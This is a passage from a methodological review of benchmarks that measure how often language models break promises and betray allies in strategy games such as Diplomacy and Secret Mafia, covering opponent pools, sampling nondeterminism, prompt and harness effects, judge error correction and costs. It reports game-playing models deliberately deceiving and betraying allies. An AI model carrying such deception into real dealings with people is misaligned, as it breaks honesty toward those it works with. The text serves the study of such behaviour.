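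The simplest remedy is to test every agent against the same fixed set of opponents. *MINDGAMES* provides such a set, the MindGames Reference Set, drawn from the highest-ranked agents in the restricted division that rarely caused errors. A new agent plays them on a fixed schedule that balances the roles, with at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each other game, and receives a rating on the competition's scale. Anyone can run these games on their own computer, so a model released next year can face the same opponents that a model faced this year.

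A frozen pool must consist of models with public weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. The pool also goes out of date. Once new models beat every member nearly all the time, the new models' scores no longer distinguish them, and their betrayal rates reflect how they treat much weaker players. Developers can also train against a public pool, deliberately or not, and their models can learn tricks that work on nobody else. This pool includes only strong, orderly and small models, so testing against it does not show how an agent treats confused players or more capable ones.

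The planned next version of the So Long Sucker benchmark includes a similar fix. Each model will take one seat against Kimi K2, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS for at least 20 games in each configuration, with separate scores for games with and without talking. This will make the models' scores comparable, which the project's developer admits they currently aren't. The benchmark will still use only one lineup of opponents, at least one of which has trouble following the game.

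Researchers would learn more from several small pools of opponents than from one large pool. A Diplomacy study could play each focal model against weaker models, models of similar strength and copies of itself, and report the betrayal rate for each pool separately. A single average can hide differences between pools. For example, a model that breaks 50% of its promises to weak players and 10% of its promises to strong ones averages 30% if it plays both equally often, which doesn't describe how it treats either group. Within each pool, the researchers can draw opponents at random for every game, as O'Neill and colleagues did with their six models, so that the standard error includes the differences among opponents.

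Claims about how models treat people require games with people. The So Long Sucker project shows what these studies need to control. Researchers should assign people to opponents at random, use the same version of the game as in the matches between models, record how experienced the players are, and pay people to finish so that players who are confused or losing don't drop out of the results. The people are also a sample of opponents, so 100 games with ten people provide less information about how a model treats people in general than 100 games with 100 people.

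## Randomness, software and prompts as hidden causes

Two studies can give a model the same seat and the same opponents and still find different betrayal rates. Some of the difference may be random, because a model can answer the same request in different ways, and playing more games averages this out. But the studies may also use different prompts, harnesses or versions of the model, and more games won't average out the effects of these differences, just as they won't average out the advantage of a good seat.

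### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A token with score *z* has a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

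In Diplomacy's notation, an order for England's army in Belgium to support France begins "A BEL S", and an order to hold is "A BEL H". Suppose the model has written "A BEL" and gives S a score of 2, H a score of 1 and everything else a negligible score. At temperature 1, England supports France 73% of the time and holds 27%. At temperature 0.5 it supports France 88% of the time, and at temperature 2 only 62%. If England faces ten such choices at temperature 1, it will support France every time in only about 4% of games. In practice the model usually reasons in writing before it gives an order, so the random choice of token that determines the order may come hundreds of tokens earlier.

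The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed, model, input text and numerical calculations are all the same, the reply will be the same. Hydari and Iqbal warn that users of a company's hosted model usually can't control all of these.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random. Replies can still vary because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The errors inside a language model are far smaller, but when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one comes first, as *How Much Determinism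 Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. The model then continues from a different text.

The order of additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how it splits up the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as concluding that varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent replies. According to a forum summary of the company's work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models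 on one's own hardware, adopted this method.

Researchers who use hosted models also depend on the provider's equipment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites tests in which the type and number of processors, the batch size and the numerical precision changed models' replies and accuracy at temperature zero. Many large models send each token through only some of their parts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of parts can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. If a service forwards requests to several providers, England's spring and fall orders may come from slightly different systems.

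### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs. They ran each setup ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. The standard deviation between runs was no smaller at temperature zero, where it ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points.

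These figures look small because each run averages over 500 tasks. If the average varies by 1.5 points from run to run, the result of a single task varies by about 1.5 × √500 ≈ 34 points. A full game of Diplomacy is more like one task than 500. One agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so on more than a third of the tasks it would succeed in some attempts and fail in others.

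Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well a model performs. With one harness, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 for consistency may therefore get a weaker player that is no more consistent.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, found the most variation in complex tasks, where an early difference can affect more decisions.

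In Diplomacy, a single word early on can make two games diverge. Suppose England offers France support for an attack, then writes in its private summary that it "promised" the support in one game and "discussed" it in another. Duffy and colleagues' harness doesn't show the model the full negotiations again when it writes its orders, so in the second game England may see no commitment and order its unit to hold. A researcher counting betrayals would attribute the result to England's character.

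### What a fixed seed does and does not fix

Many games use their own seed to generate the map and other chance events. Andrews and colleagues fixed the map and game seeds for each scenario of their Civilization VI benchmark, and the same request in the same situation always returned the same text. Claude still won some games on the standard map and lost others, because fixing these seeds does not make the model choose the same moves.

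Even with the same seed, chance events may differ between matches. Suppose a seed determines that the next three attacks in a game will succeed, fail and succeed. If a model makes one extra attack, it uses up the first result, and each later attack gets the next result in the sequence instead of the one it would have had. Opponents also react to what the model does. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that matches with the same seed may not follow the same course. In Diplomacy, a seed can fix only which country each player draws.

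*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a two-player war game that generates its maps from a stored seed. The models played at temperature 0.7 with unseeded sampling, so only the saved record of a match is reproducible, and a new match on the same map will go differently. Fixed seeds still help compare two models, because both face the same map, but a study that uses only one seed tests them on only one map.

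### Does "aggressive" describe the model or the prompt?

Duffy and colleagues noticed that models playing Diplomacy often wasted turns by ordering their units to hold, so they wrote three increasingly forceful prompts to discourage it. In the first, they told the model to support its own attacks before its allies' moves. In the second, they added that even failed attacks force enemies to defend. In the third, they claimed "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards".

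| Prompt | Share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the third version. The 95% intervals for its true win rate are about 11–60% and 60–98%. If the prompt made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the third version very probably helped. The size of the improvement is uncertain, with an interval of about 17 to 81 percentage points. The third version also included more examples of support orders, so the improvement may come from clearer instructions as well as from the aggressive tone.

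Mistral-Small looks passive with one prompt and attacks most of the time with another, so neither result shows how aggressive it is in general. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Duffy and colleagues describe Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 as aggressive and Gemini-2.5-Flash as diplomatic. They chose the simpler original prompts for their benchmark to avoid biasing the models, but even those prompts include the instructions "Expand aggressively" and "Avoid passive hold moves".

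Every model received these instructions, so they can't by themselves explain why one model was more aggressive than another. But some models may follow instructions more closely, so Kimi-K2 could be more warlike than Gemini or could just be following the prompt more closely. Researchers could test this by running both models with the original prompt, with the two instructions removed, and with instructions that urge caution. If Kimi-K2 is more aggressive in all three cases, the label fits the model reasonably well. If the order reverses under the other prompts, the researchers should say only that Kimi-K2 is more aggressive when told to expand.

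Researchers can also leave advice in a prompt by accident. Ricci wanted the models in Age of LLM to work out their own strategies from the rules, but the prompt contained the advice "Scout with a drone early" and a suggestion to push tanks into enemy territory. Tanks made up 576 of the 1,221 units the models built. The rules also favor tanks, so the effect of the advice is unknown, and Ricci could not afford to repeat the matches without it.

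Removing all guidance is not always practical either. Andrews and colleagues gave every model the same written playbook, partly because only 4 of 19 earlier development games had reached a natural end. They did not compare games with and without the playbook under the same conditions. They acknowledge that their results reflect the model's reasoning, its use of the commands and its willingness to follow advice, all mixed together.

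### The Eurogame arena study

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study that treats the model and its harness as a single player. They tested 12 combinations of nine models and four harnesses. The harnesses were existing agent programs, such as OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex, each with its own tools and way of managing the model's memory. The combinations played 480 three-player matches of ten Eurogames, a family of strategy board games that includes Carcassonne and Splendor. Players compete for resources and space but cannot talk or negotiate, so the study provides no evidence about promises or alliances. It does show how precisely a large, careful study can measure a harness's effect.

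Each configuration played every game 12 times, balanced across the three seats, for 120 appearances in all. Its score was the average share of opponents it finished ahead of, with ties counting half. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 48 matches at random from the 48 they had for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculated all the scores. They did this 5,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of results. They drew whole matches because the results within a match depend on each other, since only one player can win.

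GPT-5.6-Sol took the top two places, with 75.6% in OpenCode and 75.4% in Codex. With 120 appearances each, the interval for the difference between them is about ±9 points. The intervals for the individual averages are narrower, at about ±5 to ±7.5 points. For a single game, with 12 appearances, they are typically about ±20 to ±28 points. Narrowing the interval for the difference to ±3 points would take about nine times as many appearances, or 1,080 per configuration.

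Three models played in two harnesses each:

| Model | Comparison | Difference in average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex minus OpenCode | −0.2 points | −9.3 to 8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen Code minus OpenCode | +11.9 points | 3.2 to 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DSH minus OpenCode | +6.3 points | −3.6 to 16.0 |

Only the difference for Qwen3.8-Max is clearly larger than chance would produce. It also varied widely by game, from 42 points in favor of Qwen Code in The Castles of Burgundy to 33 points against it in Ark Nova, although each of these figures comes from 12 appearances per harness.

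In these matches, the two versions of a model faced different opponents. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller studies in which they fixed the starting seed, the seat and the opponents, and changed only the tested model and its harness. The first used 72 matches of Splendor and 7 Wonders. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than Qwen3.8-Flash in OpenCode (58.3% to 33.3%) but worse in Qwen Code (58.3% to 63.9%), so a researcher who used only one harness could have ranked either model first. But the reversal may be due to chance, because the interval for the difference between the two models' gains from switching to Qwen Code runs from −5.6 to 69.4 points, which includes zero.

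The second study used 48 matches and found a much larger effect. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.3% in OpenCode and 91.7% in Qwen Code, a gain of 58.3 points, and it did better in Qwen Code in all six matched scenarios. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash gained only 8.3 points from the same change.

The published interval for the large gain, 50 to 75 points, makes it look more certain than it is. The gain was 50 points in five scenarios and 100 in the sixth, and the interval comes from redrawing from those six numbers, which can never produce an average below 50. Zhang and colleagues also used a simpler test that counts only how many scenarios favored each harness. If the harness made no difference, all six would point the same way about 3% of the time (*p* = 0.031). They multiplied this by four because they had made four such comparisons, which gives *p* = 0.125, the lowest value possible with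 six scenarios after that correction. They consider the effect a good reason to repeat the experiment but do not treat it as established.

A harness for Diplomacy has even more parts that could affect the results, such as the number of negotiation rounds, the message limit and the private diary. None of the studies described here ran the same models through two full-press harnesses with the same seats and opponents, so the effect of the harness on betrayal rates is unknown.

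### When the experiment changes partway through

A company can update a hosted model without changing its name. Duffy and colleagues list two dated releases of Gemini-2.5-Pro, from May and June 2025, but give no date for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues recorded dated names for the DeepSeek models and undated ones for GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max. Anyone who repeats these studies using an undated name may unknowingly test a different model.

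An update during a study can also create a false difference between models. Suppose a researcher plays all of model A's games in June and all of model B's in July, and the company that hosts the opponents updates them in between. Any effect of the update will look like a difference between A and B. Playing the two models' games in random order prevents this, because the update then affects both about equally. Zhang and colleagues randomized the order in their 48-match study.

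Slow replies can also change a model's apparent behavior. In the Diplomacy harness, a player's units hold if the model repeatedly fails to answer within 30 seconds. If this happens on 4% of turns, the player's units will hold on about two turns in a 50-turn game, and the player will not give any support it promised for those turns. The provider may be responsible for the delay, since Ricci attributes some of the timeouts in Age of LLM to slow service. GPT-5.5 averaged 289 seconds per turn in that game and Grok 4.3 averaged 7, so a strict time limit could affect some models far more than others.

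Zhang and colleagues disabled retries and default moves in the seven games they added to their original three, so the software never moved on a model's behalf. This keeps researchers from mistaking a timeout for a decision, but it can leave games unfinished. Researchers who discard or restart those games should report how many there were for each model, because the remaining games may come from the model's easier positions.

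The same setting can work differently across models. Ricci requested "high" reasoning effort for all 15 models, through three providers. Some models accepted the setting directly, Claude models received a thinking-token budget instead, and Ricci could not verify that the setting had any effect on others.

The rules may also change while researchers are still collecting data. Age of LLM pools 54 matches from seven versions of the game. Players can win by launching a nuclear bomb or by destroying the enemy base with tanks. The base had eight hit points in the first 18 matches and four in the later 36, which reduced the number of tank hits needed to destroy it from four to two.

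| Matches | Nuclear wins | Tank wins | Accepted ultimatums | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 | 18 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later 36 | 28 (78%) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All 54 | 46 (85%) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The overall figure of 85% combines matches played under different versions of the rules. All eight of the other endings came in the later 36 matches, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the version had no effect. The rule change is a plausible cause, but the pairings were not balanced, so differences between models may also have contributed. Ricci uses 78% as the main estimate and acknowledges that even the later matches span four versions with smaller differences. The safest course is to freeze the rules before the first game that counts. If a serious fault forces a change, researchers should restart the count or play every model equally often under each version.

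### What to log for a rerun

Hydari and Iqbal list the layers of an agent at which its behavior can vary. For a long strategy game, they translate into the following records:

| Part of the study | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and release date, provider, time of each request, and any version code in the reply; for a model on one's own hardware, the weights |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, and reasoning effort as sent to each provider |
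| Computing | For one's own hardware, the processors, numerical precision, software version and batch settings |
| Input | The full text of every request, including the board description, diary and list of legal moves |
| Output | The model's raw reply and the order or message that the harness extracted from it |
| Harness | Code version, time limits, retries, and every move the software made by default |
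| Game | Rules version, map, seed, seats and opponents |
| Schedule | The order of the games, including those that crashed or that the researchers stopped |

Saving only the prompt template is not enough to reconstruct a request, because most of the text in a request comes from earlier turns. Researchers can check their records by feeding the saved replies from a finished game back into the harness, without calling any model. In Diplomacy, the same orders must lead to the same positions on every turn. If the replayed positions differ from the recorded ones, the records are incomplete or the software has changed.

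## Rule errors and labeling errors in counts of betrayal

A betrayal rate depends on decisions about which messages are promises and which promises the player broke. Mistakes in these decisions can make the rate wrong even if a study saves every reply and freezes its harness, and playing more games does not correct them.

### When a mistyped order looks like a lie

Suppose again that England has promised to support France's attack from Marseilles into Burgundy, and intends to do so. The correct order is "A BEL S A MAR - BUR". If England leaves off the destination, the order tells its army in Belgium to support the army in Marseilles where it stands. That is illegal because Belgium and Marseilles don't touch, so if England repeats the mistake when the harness prompts it again, its army holds. England might instead write "A BEL S A PAR - BUR". If France has a second army in Paris, this order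 is legal and the software accepts it, but it has no effect unless that army attacks Burgundy. In both cases, France gets no help and the board looks the same as it would after a betrayal.

In the Diplomacy benchmark, the game software rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. If a player has five units and each order fails independently, at least one order will fail on 27% of turns at the lower rate and on 53% at the higher rate.

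Such mistakes are especially likely when a model has promised support. The prompt lists each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support the player's own units, but not how it can support other players' units. The model has to work those orders out from the map, though it can copy most of its other orders from the list. Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely ordered support and that many of their support orders were invalid. The most forceful of the team's rewritten prompts made Mistral-Small's support orders succeed more often, so a new prompt could lower a model's betrayal count without making the model more honest.

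The default move determines which way these errors push the count. If the default is to hold, a unit given an invalid order breaks a promise of support but keeps a promise not to attack. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, the software replaces an invalid choice with "cooperate", so errors make players look more loyal. If a model tries to defect 40% of the time and writes one choice in ten incorrectly, the log will show it defecting only 36% of the time. The competition recorded no errors in 1,012 final-stage games of the prisoner's dilemma, but the organizers acknowledge that this is partly because of the replacement rule.

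### How the Diplomacy benchmark counted broken promises

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o for both parts of the count. One prompt asked it to find the promises France made during negotiation and sort them into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. Another prompt asked it to compare each promise with France's orders that turn. The overall betrayal rates of 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 51.2% for Kimi-K2 hide much larger differences between types of promise:

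| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises, making ones they can easily keep and breaking those that would limit them most. But passive play, such as Mistral-Small's frequent holds, would produce a similar pattern. A model that holds by habit will keep most promises to stay out of a neighbor's territory and break most promises to help with an attack, regardless of how it assesses its allies.

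Invalid orders also contribute to the pattern, but they probably explain only a small part of it. Suppose the judge finds that a model broke 70% of its support promises, and 14% of the model's attempts to keep one failed because of an invalid order. Then the model did not try to keep about 65% of its promises. Even if 40% of its attempts had failed, that share would still be 50%.

The wording of the prompts may inflate the count further. The prompt for finding promises lists phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. If France writes "Let's take Munich together" and Austria refuses, France may sensibly drop the plan, and the judge may record a broken promise. The prompt for checking promises defines a failure to provide promised support as a violation and has no category for an invalid order. It also includes only that turn's orders, so the judge may treat a promise about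 next year as already broken.

The difference between Gemini and Kimi-K2 is harder to dismiss. Kimi-K2 promised more joint attacks, which every model often failed to carry out, but this explains only about 3 to 6 points of the 16-point gap. Most of the gap comes from promises of defense and neutrality. When an order fails, the unit holds by default, which is usually consistent with a promise of neutrality, so failed orders are unlikely to have created the neutrality part of the gap. The comparison is still based on eight games per model and an untested judge.

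### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

To check the labels, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three different temperatures. The judges gave the same label 84% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.5. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The two published figures imply a chance agreement of 68%, which two judges would reach if each gave one label to a random 80% of the messages and the other label to the rest. A κ of 0.5 means that the judges achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. With only 50 messages, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair's κ would run from about 0.2 to 0.8.

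When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so judges who disagree 16% of the time are wrong at least 8% of the time on average. Their error rate could be higher, because both can make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely when the judges are copies of one model with the same prompt. If the prompt leads them to treat a mistyped support order as a betrayal, they can agree on every such order and be wrong each time. The paper reports no comparison with human labels, so the judges' accuracy is unknown.

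*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from language models with labels from experts. Three of the researchers labeled 128 messages from games between people, marking whether each used any of eight tactics, such as apologizing or sharing information. The team then tested three small models against these expert labels. On average, the models agreed moderately well with the experts, and better than crowd workers did. The prompt mattered more than the choice of model, and prompts with both instructions and examples worked best. Apologies and compliments were easy to label, while statements of personal thoughts were much harder.

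The experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.678, but this can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 0.5 because Li and colleagues used a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. They chose it because κ can be low when one label is rare, even if the judges agree on nearly every message. The two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. If two judges each use one label 80% of the time, estimated chance agreement is 68% under κ and 32% under AC1, so raw agreement of 84% gives a κ of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.76. Studies should therefore report raw agreement and how common each label is, along with their chosen statistic.

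This validation is the better of the two because it has a human reference, but it would not be enough for a study of betrayal. Recognizing a broken promise requires the orders and the rules as well as the message, whereas an apology can be recognized from the message alone. Li and colleagues tested their judges on messages written by people, then used one to compare people with language models. If that judge is less accurate on text from models, its errors could account for part of the measured difference.

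### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can calculate the effect on the betrayal rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of broken promises that it labels as broken. Its specificity is the share of kept promises that it labels as kept. The rate it reports will on average be

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

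Suppose a judge correctly labels 85% of broken promises and 85% of kept ones. If model A breaks 20 of every 100 promises, the judge catches 17 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 80 kept ones, for an observed rate of 29%. If model B breaks 40 of every 100, the judge catches 34 and wrongly flags 9 of the 60 kept ones, for an observed rate of 43%. The labeling errors shrink the gap between the models from 20 percentage points to 14.

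A smaller gap takes more data to detect. If promises were independent, a study with perfect labels would need about 80 promises per model for 80% power, and a study with this judge would need about 180. Promises from the same game are related, so real studies need more than these figures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation:

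true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For model A this gives (0.29 + 0.85 − 1)/0.70 = 20%. The correction removes the bias but does not recover the lost precision, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges the random error as well as the gap.

Researchers also have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labeled promises, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they label 100 broken and 100 kept promises and find that the judge classifies 85% of each group correctly. For a model with a true betrayal rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, even if the judge then labels an unlimited number of promises. A study that reports an interval of 2 points from thousands of judged promises has probably ignored this uncertainty.

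Without such labels, the rate of betrayal in the Diplomacy benchmark is very uncertain. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, Gemini's observed rate of 35.2% corresponds to a true rate of 29%. If the specificity is only 70%, because the judge often mistakes proposals and failed orders for betrayals, the true rate is 9%.

Comparing models is even riskier if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose model A breaks 30% of its promises and model B breaks 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% for both. A writes clear promises and valid orders, so the judge's specificity for A is 95%. B makes vague proposals and mistypes its orders, so the specificity for B is 75%. The observed rates are then 29% for A and 37% for B, which puts the models in the wrong order.

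Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences this large in practice. He summarizes a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When the model Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When J differs between models, applying the same correction to both can mislead researchers. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. He advises researchers to estimate J separately for each model and report the difference, which he calls ΔJ. For a betrayal study, this means having people label a sample of promises from every model rather than one pooled sample.

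### When other players' errors affect the result

An invalid move can also change the game for everyone else. In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, 444 of the 882 games of Secret Mafia (50.3%) contained at least one error. Players who made two invalid votes in a row were out of the game. Games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12.

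The organizers conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings partly reward surviving other players' errors. These are the figures for four of the agents in the division for small open-weight models:

| Agent | Rank | Games | Games with its own errors | Games with others' errors | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 1 | 130 | 4 | 129 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | 2 | 132 | 10 | 131 | 64.4% |
| Odyssean | 3 | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46.2% |
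| Phoenix | 5 | 132 | 111 | 92 | 13.6% |

Judging by the number of games each agent played, Phoenix took part in almost every game in this division, so its errors alone affected most of them. Avoiding errors probably helped the leaders finish ahead of Phoenix, but it does not explain the order among the leaders, since Odyssean made no errors and still won less often than RLGaming and Tungsten. Those two agents may have been better at deception or at taking advantage of opponents who could not follow the game.

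Such errors can also distort betrayal rates, because a neighbor whose orders keep failing is a tempting target. If more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before reaching half its normal length, *MINDGAMES* suggests treating a ranking mainly as a measure of how well agents cope with others' failures. It also recommends reporting error-free games separately, along with how often each agent and its opponents forfeited.

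### Separating mistakes from decisions

A label of "kept" or "broken" combines several different events. Suppose England makes 100 promises of support over many games, and the logs show the following:

| What happened | Promises |
|---|---|
| England wrote the promised order | 50 |
| England tried to write it but made a mistake | 12 |
| England could never have carried out the promise | 10 |
| The ally released England from the promise | 5 |
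| England planned to keep the promise but wrote a different order | 8 |
| England planned to break the promise and did | 15 |

A simple count gives a betrayal rate of 50%. But only 85 of the promises were possible to keep and still in force, and England deliberately broke 15 of those, or 18%. Adding the eight unexplained changes of plan raises the rate to 27%. Publishing the whole table lets readers choose a definition and see how much it changes the rate.

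Software can identify some of these cases without a judge. It can compare the model's raw reply with the promised order to find a wrong unit or a missing destination, and the rules program can check whether the promised support was ever legal. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a similar method for chatbots that promise things they cannot do, such as sending a reminder without a scheduling tool. A model extracts the promise, and fixed rules then decide in most cases whether the chatbot could have kept it. The complete procedure agreed with human labels at a κ of 0.70, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms.

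Later messages determine whether a promise was still in force. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests agents in group chats where the person who received a promise may confirm it, cancel it, transfer it to someone else or explain that it has become impossible. Diplomacy players do the same when they change their plans. If England has promised France support in Burgundy and France then tells England to forget about it, England's failure to give that support is not a betrayal.

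To check intent, researchers need evidence from before the players reveal their orders. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied games between people and Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. They asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating and to mark which of their messages were lies. They count a commitment as broken if the promised action is missing from the final orders, but note that this can be an honest mistake and that a player who later claims to have mistyped an order may be lying. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, the models already record such intentions in their summaries, and comparing these with the orders would separate many planned betrayals from mistakes.

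People still need to label a sample, because players rarely state their promises as complete orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 4,466 passages from Diplomacy messages that concerned moves or agreements, and only 598 (13%) contained all the necessary details. The labelers should not see the judge's answers, and the sample should include messages in which the judge found no promise, since otherwise the promises it missed will go unnoticed. Tang and colleagues drew half of their sample from replies their software had flagged and half from the rest. A study that samples this way should weight each half by its group's share of all replies before estimating sensitivity and specificity.

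Researchers should divide the remaining deliberate betrayals by the number of promises made, separating promises the player could gain by breaking from the rest. Suppose that for 30 of England's 85 valid promises, a different legal order offered a good chance of capturing a center, and that 12 of its 15 deliberate betrayals were among those 30. England then broke 40% of the promises it stood to gain by breaking and about 5% of the others. Researchers should identify these opportunities from the position before orders are revealed, because England had to decide without knowing what the other players would do. They should apply the same definition to kept and broken promises, because almost every betrayal would seem profitable if they looked for a motive only afterward.

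## What a game costs, and how to learn more from each one

Rotating the seats and varying the opponents make a study more reliable, but both require more games. How many games researchers can play depends largely on the cost of each game, which has ranged from under $1 to more than $200.

### Where the money goes

Companies charge for language models by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). In the Diplomacy harness that Duffy and colleagues built, each player's model has to reply at least five times per turn: once in each of three negotiation rounds, once to summarize them and once to give orders. A 50-turn game with seven players therefore needs at least 1,750 replies. If a model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 500 for each reply, 1,750 replies use 14 million input tokens and 875,000 output tokens. At March 2026 prices, that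 would cost about $0.73 with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and $55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Duffy and colleagues reported in 2025 that a 24-billion-parameter model could complete a game for about $1. Their 20-game benchmark cost $15 for Mistral-Small ($0.75 per game) and $250 for o3 ($12.50 per game). Small models played the other six seats, so o3's seat accounted for nearly all of the $12.50. A game with o3 in all seven seats would have cost about $83.

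Civilization VI costs more because the model controls every unit and city itself, which takes thousands of commands per game. Andrews and colleagues report that each game costs $31 to $229 in fees and takes 2 to 8 hours on an ordinary computer. Playing 100 games one after another would take 8 to 33 days.

| Game | Cost per game | Games for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, Mistral-Small in one seat (2025) | $0.75 | 1,333 |
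| Diplomacy, o3 in one seat (2025) | $12.50 | 80 |
| Diplomacy, o3 in all seven seats (estimate) | $83 | 12 |
| Civilization V, GPT-OSS-120B in one seat (December 2025) | $0.86 | 1,163 |
| Civilization V, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its own seat only (March 2026) | $52 | 19 |
| Civilization VI, one model (2026) | $31–229 | 4–32 |

The cost per turn also rises during a game. When Chen and colleagues had models play Civilization V in *Vox Deorum*, the description of the game grew steadily, reaching 100,000 tokens on some turns, while the models' replies stayed about the same length. If the input grew in proportion to the turn number, the second half of a game would have three times as many input tokens as the first. The real ratio is lower because even the first turn needs a description.

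### Why new models stay expensive

AI is getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. A summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a science test on which o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents per question.

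If the cost of playing Diplomacy followed the trend of falling 13-fold per year, playing as well as o3 did in the $250 benchmark would have cost about $10 fifteen months later. But the trend may not apply to Diplomacy, since the rate varies widely even between similar tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold annual decline for one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold decline for another.

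More importantly, these estimates compare different models at the same level of performance. A researcher who wants to know how often the newest model betrays its allies has to pay that model's price, because a cheaper model with the same test scores may treat its allies differently. In Chen and colleagues' later benchmark, CivBench V, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B read similar amounts of text per game, but Sonnet's seat cost about 79 times as much.

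Falling prices therefore help more with the opponents and the judge, which may need only a certain level of ability, than with the focal player.

### Shorter games, weaker opponents and less talk

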